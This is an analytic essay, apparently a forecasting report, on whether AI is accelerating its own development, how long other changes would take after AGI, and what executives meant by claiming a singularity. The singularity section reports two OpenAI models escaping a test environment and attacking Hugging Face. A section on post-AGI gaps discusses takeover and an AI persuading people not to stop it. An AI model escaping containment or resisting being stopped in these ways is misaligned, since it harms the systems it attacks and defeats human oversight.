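They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Across past models, each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points to the index, which corresponds to a value of 6.5 in their formula. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much as doubling compute.

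That leaves the gain in research productivity, which has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, per point on the index. Each extra point requires algorithms that are about 15 per cent more efficient. With a return of 1, keeping up the pace then takes about 15 per cent more research effort, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. If a model that is one point better makes research at least 15 per cent more productive, progress can keep its pace without new staff or chips. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to it had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

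The estimate of the actual gain starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies didn't clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded.

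The 9 per cent is therefore an average over the whole period, and it relies on a survey that Cunningham and colleagues think very likely exaggerates. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI help was very unlikely to be worth as much as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. A wider METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

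Some evidence supports a figure between these. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

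Both percentages change a good deal under other reasonable assumptions. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Actual gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| As Cunningham and colleagues have it | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year, not threefold | 23% | 9% |
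| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Staff are four times as productive, but are only a third of research costs | 15% | 3% |
| The gain per point has risen steadily from zero | 15% | 17% for the latest point |

The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate of progress across every stage of building a model. Cunningham and colleagues list it but use the threefold figure, which covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The wider estimate is arguably the better match because the index measures finished models, and using it puts the condition within reach. The fifth and sixth rows are strong evidence against that. Salaries do seem to make up only part of the cost of research, and making one part of the work four times as productive raises overall productivity by less than that.

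The last row matters because the test is about what the next model adds. If the first few points added almost nothing to research, the most recent ones must have added more than the average. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain is probably rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. But if the real effect on staff was twofold and the gain per point rose steadily from zero, the latest point added only about 9 per cent.

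The calculation also leaves out money. Better models bring in revenue, which buys more chips, which help make better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is obviously already at work within AI companies. Including it would lower the 15 per cent threshold, though they expect the loop to be slower than the one through algorithms.

### Easy discoveries and hard ones

An average gain also doesn't show which parts of research AI can do. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that is good at picking low apples. A company with such an agent would make a burst of easy discoveries without human help, then need people again for the harder ones.

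Anthropic tested how much its models could speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. The original code must have had a lot of room for improvement to allow a 52-fold speedup.

METR's test started from code that people had already spent two years improving. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, and gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve the code further. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best model, Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5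 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. Older models made no gains that held up when checked.

The best agents were cheaper than people for a small budget but more expensive for a large one. The easiest gains may already be gone when the next model is tested, so 1.5 per cent per run can't be treated as a steady rate of progress. Since the test in July 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models.

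AI also seems to be getting better at choosing what to work on, which many people expected to remain a human job. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of its researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can complete only much shorter tasks in real research than its benchmark results suggest. He found that between June and October 2026, the length of the tasks AI could reliably complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly than popular forecasts had predicted. If he is right, a one-point gain on a benchmark index helps research less than it appears to, and the 9 per cent figure should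 rise more slowly than the index.

### Is progress already getting faster?

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, studying unreleased models, records of computing power and interviews with staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's own version of the capabilities index 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger Zvi quotes this as the main result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

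METR was confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

If training compute kept growing at its usual rate, the other sources of progress must have sped up by more than the overall pace did. Typical published estimates have compute growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. At those rates, doubling the overall pace without faster compute growth would require algorithms to improve more than three times as fast as before. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a 20 per cent chance, and superforecasters 8 per cent, that by 2029 algorithms and compute together would be growing three times as fast. Anthropic seems to have achieved a good part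 of that threefold speed-up in one year.

This is strong evidence that the loop exists, but it doesn't show whether the loop can sustain itself. Suppose AI made research twice as productive and then never improved again. Progress would double in speed, then slow down as ideas got harder to find, unless staff and chips kept growing quickly enough to compensate. The first year would look much like the first year of a self-sustaining acceleration.

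Other inputs were growing too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. If Anthropic did anything similar, part of the effect METR attributed to AI came from running far more AI.

METR said its estimate might be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate might also be too low, if automating more of the research speeds progress up further. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion, because its view had changed several times during the investigation. Readers can't check much of this, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement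 in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, argued that publishing the evidence might show competitors how to go faster.

Anthropic's staff reported a much bigger effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, that doubling would pass the 15 per cent test if the new model was less than about 4.5 points better than Mythos 5. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

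AI progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI speeding up its own development. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures. It began around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a feedback loop isn't needed to explain it.

People still lead most AI development. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that it was handing a growing share of that work to AI systems, but that no system could yet design and build its own successor. The company's staff told METR that research was going faster mainly because AI assisted them, and much less because of work AI did entirely on its own. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

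Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the first tasks Claude takes over are probably the easiest to hand over, and its share of the work may differ from its share of the discoveries. Even a correct forecast of how fast automation spreads wouldn't show how much each better model adds to research, which is the quantity used in the 15 per cent test.

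OpenAI's progress in pretraining has sped up too. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. It began falling much faster in 2026.

The change looks sharp partly because the years before it were slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because OpenAI was getting most of its progress from later stages of training. He also reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it.

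OpenAI attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. On that account, most of the faster progress comes from growing inputs. Pachocki expects automation's share to grow, and thinks AI could bring a surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

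The clearest evidence of a self-sustaining loop would be a company whose models kept improving faster and faster after its chips, staff and spending had stopped growing. Nobody has run that experiment, and the world's AI computing power is still more than tripling each year.

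## Would other changes follow quickly or over decades?

Even if an AI company's models began to improve faster and faster without outside help, hospitals, offices and factories could still look much the same a year later. When they changed would depend on how long each later development took to follow, and few forecasters have published estimates of those delays.

### Four gaps after AGI

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates how long four other developments would take after the arrival of AGI, which he defines as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives even odds that AGI will arrive by 2034.

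| Development | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within | Middle date if AGI comes in 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years | 2038 |
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | Not given | 2044 |
| AI could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years | 2044 |
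| Point of no return | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years | 2044 |

The AI that surpasses the geniuses could be several systems, with one excelling at physics and another at music. The AI that could bring a century of technology in a year would need to control resources such as laboratories and factories. After the point of no return, people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that tried to eliminate them. Either the AI could do it at once, or it would control so much of the government and economy that people could no longer change course. Alexander calls his figures for this gap a "hand-wavey attempt" to combine some of the others.

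The middle estimates seem to put the major changes within a single decade. They come even closer together in the scenario Alexander considers most likely, in which AGI arrives in 2031 and, by the late 2030s, AI has automated more than half of jobs and can advance technology by a century in a year.

His quartiles are much less dramatic, and they are too far apart for "ten years" to be a good summary of his forecast. He sees a one-in-four chance that the century-in-a-year AI comes more than 50 years after AGI, which would be after 2084 if AGI came in 2034. His three figures for this gap rise by a factor of five each time, from 2 to 10 to 50 years. If that pattern continued in both directions, the gap would have about a one-in-six chance of being less than a year and the same chance of being more than a century.

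AGI is therefore a more useful choke point for forecasting some developments than others. The middle half of Alexander's estimates for the date of AGI covers 18 years, from 2027 to 2045. The middle half for the gap between AGI and genius-level AI covers only 9 years, so a forecaster who learned the date of AGI would know a good deal about when genius-level AI would follow. The middle half for the gap between AGI and a century of technological progress in one year covers 48 years, so the same forecaster would still know very little about when that would happen.

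Alexander expects genius-level AI soon after AGI because in many fields AI has gone from below a child's level to an expert's within a few years. Chess and Go programs also took only a few years to go from beating professionals to beating everyone. But developers have less training data for work beyond the human range. AI's skills are also uneven, so a system might outdo experts in a contest and still fail at some simple part of their job.

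He compares the spread of AI through knowledge work with that of the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has spread faster than the PC so far, so he halves the figure to about 10 years. He gives no 75 per cent figure because he thinks other changes would have made the question obsolete by then. In most of his scenarios, superhuman AI arrives before human-level AI has finished spreading.

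### One question asked two ways

AI researchers as a group seem to expect far longer gaps, but the wording of the survey questions may account for much of the length. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed them four times since 2016. The latest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, collected answers in December 2024 and appeared in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the project wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 10 per cent replied.

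The survey asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they will be able to do the same for every occupation. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50 per cent chance of each.

| Edition | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
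| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

A job is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the forecast dates for the two should be nearly the same. Slow adoption can't explain a gap between them, because both questions tell respondents to consider only what is feasible. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi asked whether the respondents really expected people to have AI that does everything better than they can and then leave it unused for several generations.

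AI Impacts does not know the reason, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, its report on the 2023 edition, suggests several. Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, respondents consider four (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name a job they expect to be among the last that machines can do. Thinking through examples may make full automation seem harder. People may also picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or think about adoption despite instructions to consider only feasibility. The jobs they most often named as among the last were in computing and mathematics, which are among the first that AI companies have since begun to automate.

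The forecasts also vary with the format of the answer. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of an event. The other half gave the chance by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023, the people who gave years put machines that could do every task 17 years away, and those who gave chances put them 34 years away. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. A date like 2116 was 93 years away, so for many respondents it probably comes from the far end of the fitted curve, not their answers.

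*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the difference between tasks and occupations to framing. But it describes the first milestone as AI that does most professions as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than the survey's. A reader who relied on that description would find a gap of several decades reasonable.

The survey also asked directly what would happen after machines could do every task. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that global technological progress would become dramatically faster within 2 years, and an 80 per cent chance within 30. For AI vastly better than humans at all professions, the figures were 10 and 60 per cent. A smooth curve through each pair of answers, with time on a logarithmic scale, reaches 50 per cent at about 8 years for faster progress and about 19 for vastly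 superhuman AI. Respondents also gave roughly even odds that a feedback loop would make progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

These gaps resemble Alexander's and are hard to reconcile with the dates for occupations. If technology will probably speed up dramatically within 30 years of machines being able to do every task, it is strange to expect some jobs to remain beyond those machines' abilities for another 30 years. In an older poll, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050 and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later.

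None of these people has a record of forecasting such events. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts argues that the sample is less biased than critics suppose, partly because the invitations did not mention risk. But it recommends treating the answers as rough estimates. It also thinks the latest survey includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues.

Some experts apparently expect enormous changes without AGI. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel about AI that could outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI existed. Assuming they did, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that this would happen by 2039 and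 a 50 per cent chance by 2050.

Together these figures give only about a 20 per cent chance by 2039. Yet the experts gave, on average, a 35 per cent chance that AI's effect on society by 2040 would be at least as important as that of agriculture. The comparison is rough, because one figure comes from medians and the other is an average, but it suggests that some experts think the largest changes could come before AGI.

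### Speed limits on adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that AGI is an event worth dating, have made the best-known argument for a long delay between advances in AI and their effects. *Lab vs. Life* quotes their forecast that AI's transformative effects will be "slow (on the timescale of decades)". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that AI helps or harms people when someone deploys it, not when a laboratory develops it, and that a long chain of causes connects the two. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself.

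In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides the path from invention to wider change into stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can go. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and some people start using them. Then organisations, business models, laws and habits have to change.

His example of that last stage is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they redesigned whole factories around many small motors, which took decades. Smarter engineers could have designed the new layouts sooner, but owners would still have had to pay for the buildings and retrain the workers.

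Sometimes a product also has to be in use before anyone can improve it. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers needed experience on real roads, which they could get only as the cars became safe enough to drive there.

Narayanan cites early estimates that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He puts the resulting labour productivity gain at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people get about 25 per cent more done in an hour with AI. Even if they got four times as much done in an hour with AI as without it, productivity would rise by about 10 per cent at most until they used AI for more of their work.

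More recent evidence supports this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, quotes the company's Peter McCrory as seeing no significant effect of AI on the American labour market in July 2026, when Anthropic's own staff were already reporting large gains from AI. So AI can become much more capable before most workplaces change. But this is weaker evidence about the gaps after AGI, because AI could not yet do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, the point from which Alexander measures those gaps.

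Economists have also forecast what would happen if AI improved very quickly. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a study of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters. In the study's rapid scenario, AI can do years of research in days by 2030 and act as independently as a chief executive. The economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance.

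Even in that scenario, after two decades of extraordinarily capable AI, the economists expected about 55 per cent of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. The share was about 63 per cent in 2025. If AI progress was slow, they expected it to be 59 per cent in 2050, only four percentage points higher than in the first scenario.

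High employment need not mean that AI does little of the work, because people can move to other jobs. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme case in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Economic growth then rises to 15 per cent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Alexander's diffusion gap could therefore end while most adults still have jobs.

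### Ordinary labour or a country of geniuses?

Some disagreements that seem to be about how quickly other changes would follow are really about how capable AI will be. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The staff and the public therefore disagreed mainly about how capable AI will be, not about how it would affect jobs.

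In a 2025 debate on Epoch AI's podcast, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagreed about how long it would take for economic growth to exceed 5 per cent a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil thought it would take about 35 years, and Barnett thought 10 to 15.

Barnett also considered growth of 30 per cent a year. He expected AI capable of producing such growth within 10 to 15 years, perhaps sooner. But he was only 70 to 80 per cent sure that the growth would follow, even if AI matched people at everything and was cheap to run. His median estimate for reaching that growth rate was therefore 20 years or slightly more.

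Those extra years reflect his doubt that the growth will ever follow, not the time he expected the economy to take to respond. If the growth has a 75 per cent chance of ever following the AI, the overall chance reaches a half only at the date by which he is two-thirds sure the AI will exist, which is later than the median date for the AI. Much of an apparently long gap between two events in a forecast can come from this kind of doubt about the later one.

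Neither Barnett nor Erdil liked Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as a picture of how AI would transform the economy. Barnett expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary work, such as manufacturing and routine maintenance, because so little of the economy's income goes to biologists. Some people reply that researchers are worth much more than their pay because everyone benefits from their discoveries, but Erdil found it implausible that the difference was so large. Barnett added that an AI company could not collect most of this extra value, so it would have little reason to devote most of its computing power to biology.

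Erdil also doubted that brilliance in one field would lead to a surge of new technology. Science may depend on mathematics, but mathematics is one input to a process with perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks, and automating it would leave the other bottlenecks in place.

He thought the ordinary skills would be the hardest to automate. Chess programs needed about a 100,000-fold combined improvement in computing power and software to get from middling club player to world champion. People vary that much at chess, he argued, because evolution never selected for it. They vary far less at handling objects or adjusting a plan when something goes wrong, which suggests that evolution has already refined those skills and that machines will struggle to match them.

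Some of Erdil's evidence is now out of date. He pointed out that Claude had needed about 72 hours to get through one early cave in a Pokémon game. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that take people about three hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert had expected AI to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. AI has clearly got better at long tasks, at least in software. Erdil's argument about physical skills has held up better, because skill at software doesn't show that a machine can assemble furniture, to use Barnett's example.

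### Which capabilities speed up?

AI might improve quickly at some kinds of work and slowly at others. Cunningham and colleagues' model of self-improvement allows for this by separating narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output in the rest of the economy. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow capabilities, so AI could keep getting better at improving AI while economic growth hardly changed.

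Broad capabilities keep pace with algorithms only if better algorithms continue to raise them as strongly as before. Suppose the feedback loops have a total strength of 1.1, which is enough for algorithms to improve at an accelerating rate, but each 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency weakens the response of broad capabilities by 0.3 per cent. The test for broad capabilities subtracts 0.3 from 1.1, which gives 0.8, so their growth slows down.

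A lack of data could cause this weakening. A company can quickly find out whether new code trains a model faster, but it may take years to learn whether a new way of running a school was a good idea, and even then nobody can be sure. Cunningham and colleagues call the clean division a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and might eventually spread further.

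Making a century of progress in a decade would require AI that can do research in general, not only AI research. Even with strong evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, forecasters can't predict when a disease will be cured unless the same AI is also good at biology.

### Could AI organise its own adoption?

The main reply to the case for slow diffusion is that capable AI could do much of the work needed to adopt it. Alexander points out that a company adopting computers had to hire an IT department and security experts and buy specialist software. AGI could do the work of all of these. A company could sign a contract one day, and the AI could start connecting itself to the company's systems the next. It could even plan how to train the human staff.

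AGI could speed up its own adoption where the work of adopting it is knowledge work. Businesses took decades to adopt computers partly because few people knew how to install them and redesign an office around them, and AGI would remove that shortage. New companies could also use AI from the start and take customers from older ones that were slow to change. AGI would probably help less where adoption requires constructing buildings, negotiating with a union, waiting for a court to decide who is liable, or persuading a legislature.

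Alexander agrees that regulation is a very strong reason to expect a longer gap, and it accounts for almost all of the chance he gives to a diffusion gap of more than ten years. But he puts the regulatory delay for Waymo's self-driving cars at only about five years. He also expects success in kinds of work that need no government approval to provide evidence that persuades regulators elsewhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that many of the limits on how quickly AI spreads lie outside the AI, so a cleverer AI would not remove them by itself. They also think that many of these limits should exist. In their view, how long other changes take to follow is partly a choice, and a society could choose to slow the spread of AI. That would be harder if companies and countries were competing to adopt it first, and neither side of the argument can say how strong that pressure would be.

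Slow diffusion could also rule out Alexander's century of technological progress in a year, if each generation of technology had to spread before the next could follow, and spreading took more than a year. Alexander counters that people discovered more technology between 2025 and 2026 than in the century from 4100 to 4000 BC. This shows that progress can speed up enormously, but that speedup took about six thousand years, so it doesn't help much in judging whether another could happen in ten years.

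Some developments hardly depend on diffusion. A laboratory could build superintelligent AI without any other business adopting it. Alexander thinks the quickest route to the point of no return is an AI so persuasive that it convinces people not to stop it, which could happen before AI has spread widely or become superintelligent in other ways. The argument from slow diffusion is therefore strong when applied to employment and economic growth, but much weaker for dangers that begin inside an AI company.

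### A new drug, step by step

Doctors testing a pill meant to slow a kidney disease might have to watch each patient for two years to see whether it works. The table uses invented round numbers to show where very capable AI could save time.

| Step | Without AI | With AI | What AI can't shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a target in the body and design a molecule | 4 years | 6 months | Some laboratory experiments |
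| Test the drug in animals and make enough for trials | 1.5 years | 1 year | The time side effects take to appear |
| Run small trials for safety and dose | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | The time patients spend on each dose |
| Run a large trial | 4 years | 3 years | Two years of watching each patient |
| Get the regulator's approval | 1 year | 6 months | Inspections and human decisions |
| Reach half the patients who need it | 5 years | 3 years | Building factories, agreeing prices with insurers |
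| **Total** | **18 years** | **9.5 years** | |

AI makes the design work eight times as fast, but the whole process only about twice as fast. If design took no time, the drug would still need nine years. In the large trial, AI saves a year by finding suitable patients sooner and analysing the results immediately, but it can't make kidneys fail or recover faster. Researchers could cut the two years of watching patients only by finding an early sign in the blood that reliably predicted the outcome, and they would need earlier patients' long-term results to show that it did.

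AI might help more by choosing better drugs to test. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter human trials now succeeds, and AI raises this to one in two. The same number of trials would then produce five times as many successful drugs, although each would still take as long to test. For a disease against which many drugs have failed, the first success could come many years earlier.

Companies can also test many drugs at the same time. If AI designed 200 good ones in its first year, hardly any would win approval for about six years, and then most would do so within a year or two of each other, because they would take a similar time to get from design to approval. The number of willing patients and trial centres would limit how many could be tested at once and spread the rest over later years.

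Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the top quarter of an expert panel expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50 per cent of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected 10 per cent. On the timetable above, design of a drug approved in 2040 would have to start in about 2027 without AI, or around the beginning of 2034 with it. If AGI arrived in Alexander's median year, it could have designed hardly any of the new drugs of 2040, so any large share would have to come from less capable AI in the years before.

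## How could anyone tell that a singularity had begun?

If a new drug still takes nine or ten years to reach patients, people could live through the first years of a singularity without seeing much of it. Yet several heads of AI companies announced in 2025 and 2026 that one had begun, or nearly had. Anyone can check such an announcement if the speaker's meaning is clear.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Meaning he gave |
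|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We are past the event horizon" | None |
| 19 May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "We're at the foothills of the singularity" | "The era that we're in" |
| 22 July 2026 | Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX | "We are in the Singularity" | None |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | None |
| 22 November 2026 | Musk | Superintelligence has arrived, and so has the singularity | None |

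### What the speakers meant

Altman's first claim opens his essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He didn't define "singularity" there, but he described a gradual change in which "the singularity happens bit by bit" and people soon take each new marvel for granted. AI was already helping people build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence, which places it after the start of the singularity. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to come first and cause the singularity.

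Hassabis ended Google's developer conference with his remark about foothills. In an interview a few hours later, he said that he took the singularity to mean "the era that we're in" (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*). Under that definition, his claim could hardly be wrong. The definition also fits poorly with his foothills remark, which suggests that the singularity is still ahead. He was clearer about what he expected next, predicting that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner (Axios, 2026, *DeepMind CEO*).

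Musk applied the word "singularity" to three very different events in ten months. At the start of February, he saw the beginning of the singularity in a website where AI agents posted messages to one another (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). In July, he was replying to a post about recent advances in AI. These included an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). His November post came two days after a researcher at Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk didn't say which model was superintelligent or give any evidence.

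The psychologist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term, so in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* he tried several definitions himself and found that AI met none of them. His complaint is a little unfair to Hassabis, who did give a meaning, but right about Musk and mostly right about Altman. Each of the four meanings needs its own test.

### Infinity and the runaway loop

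Nobody could observe growth reaching infinity, because every measurement is finite. At most, people could see each round of improvement take less time than the last, with no apparent limit on how short the rounds could get.

Release dates show how misleading the approach can be. Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next leading model, then 73. Each wait was about 40 per cent as long as the one before. If the pattern had continued, the next three waits would have been 29, 12 and 5 days, and infinitely many models would have come out within about seven weeks. Instead, the gap averaged about 60 days in 2026. Companies also choose when to release a model and what to call it, so release dates are a poor measure of progress.

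A runaway loop is easier to test for. AI systems would have to keep producing better successors without the improvements shrinking or depending on people. Hoque argues in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins* that improvement would stop today if the people left. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

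AI can already do much of the work in between. Shivam describes an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open-ended problem in AI safety research. They achieved 97 per cent of the available improvement, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers who had worked for about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the rules for scoring it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that the threshold had not been met and that he doubted Altman believed it had, because Altman had recently given March 2028 as the date by which AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research. Russell's reply is convincing if "singularity" means the complete loop.

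Axios set a lower standard, describing the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, would meet that standard.

But much older events might meet it too. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft says that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age. Programmers have done the same with compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a machine can run. If machines only have to help make better machines, the singularity has no obvious starting date.

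Crowcroft's comparison is weaker against the full loop, because better AI may supply more researchers, whereas a better compiler only saves programmers time. He also accepted that a time when AI makes most of the improvements to AI is "slowly arriving".

### Has prediction failed?

If the future had become unpredictable, forecasts made a year ahead would do no better than guesses, and forecasters would not improve by learning from their mistakes. A few surprises would not be enough to show this, since earthquakes surprise people every year.

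Vinge expected the event that set off the singularity to surprise people, perhaps even the researchers involved. There have certainly been surprises. According to Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’*, the OpenAI models had been attacking Hugging Face for several days before OpenAI's team realised the models had reached the open internet.

Yet some forecasts have done well. In June 2025, Altman predicted that 2026 would probably bring AI systems that could work out new insights. In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for decades. If the world was already past the event horizon when Altman wrote his essay, he was still able to forecast a year ahead.

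Many forecasters have also erred in the same direction, by underestimating AI progress. By May 2026, for example, AI had almost reached the level that experts had forecast for the end of the year on long software tasks. Forecasters who keep making this error can correct for it by predicting faster progress. Large, frequent errors in no particular direction would be much harder to correct for, and nobody has shown that AI forecasts have errors of that kind.

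Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at Cambridge, told Al Jazeera that he understood the singularity as the point where AI transforms civilisation in ways people can't control or predict. He thought AI had not reached that point, and preferred Hassabis's term, "foothills".

### Nordhaus's scoreboard

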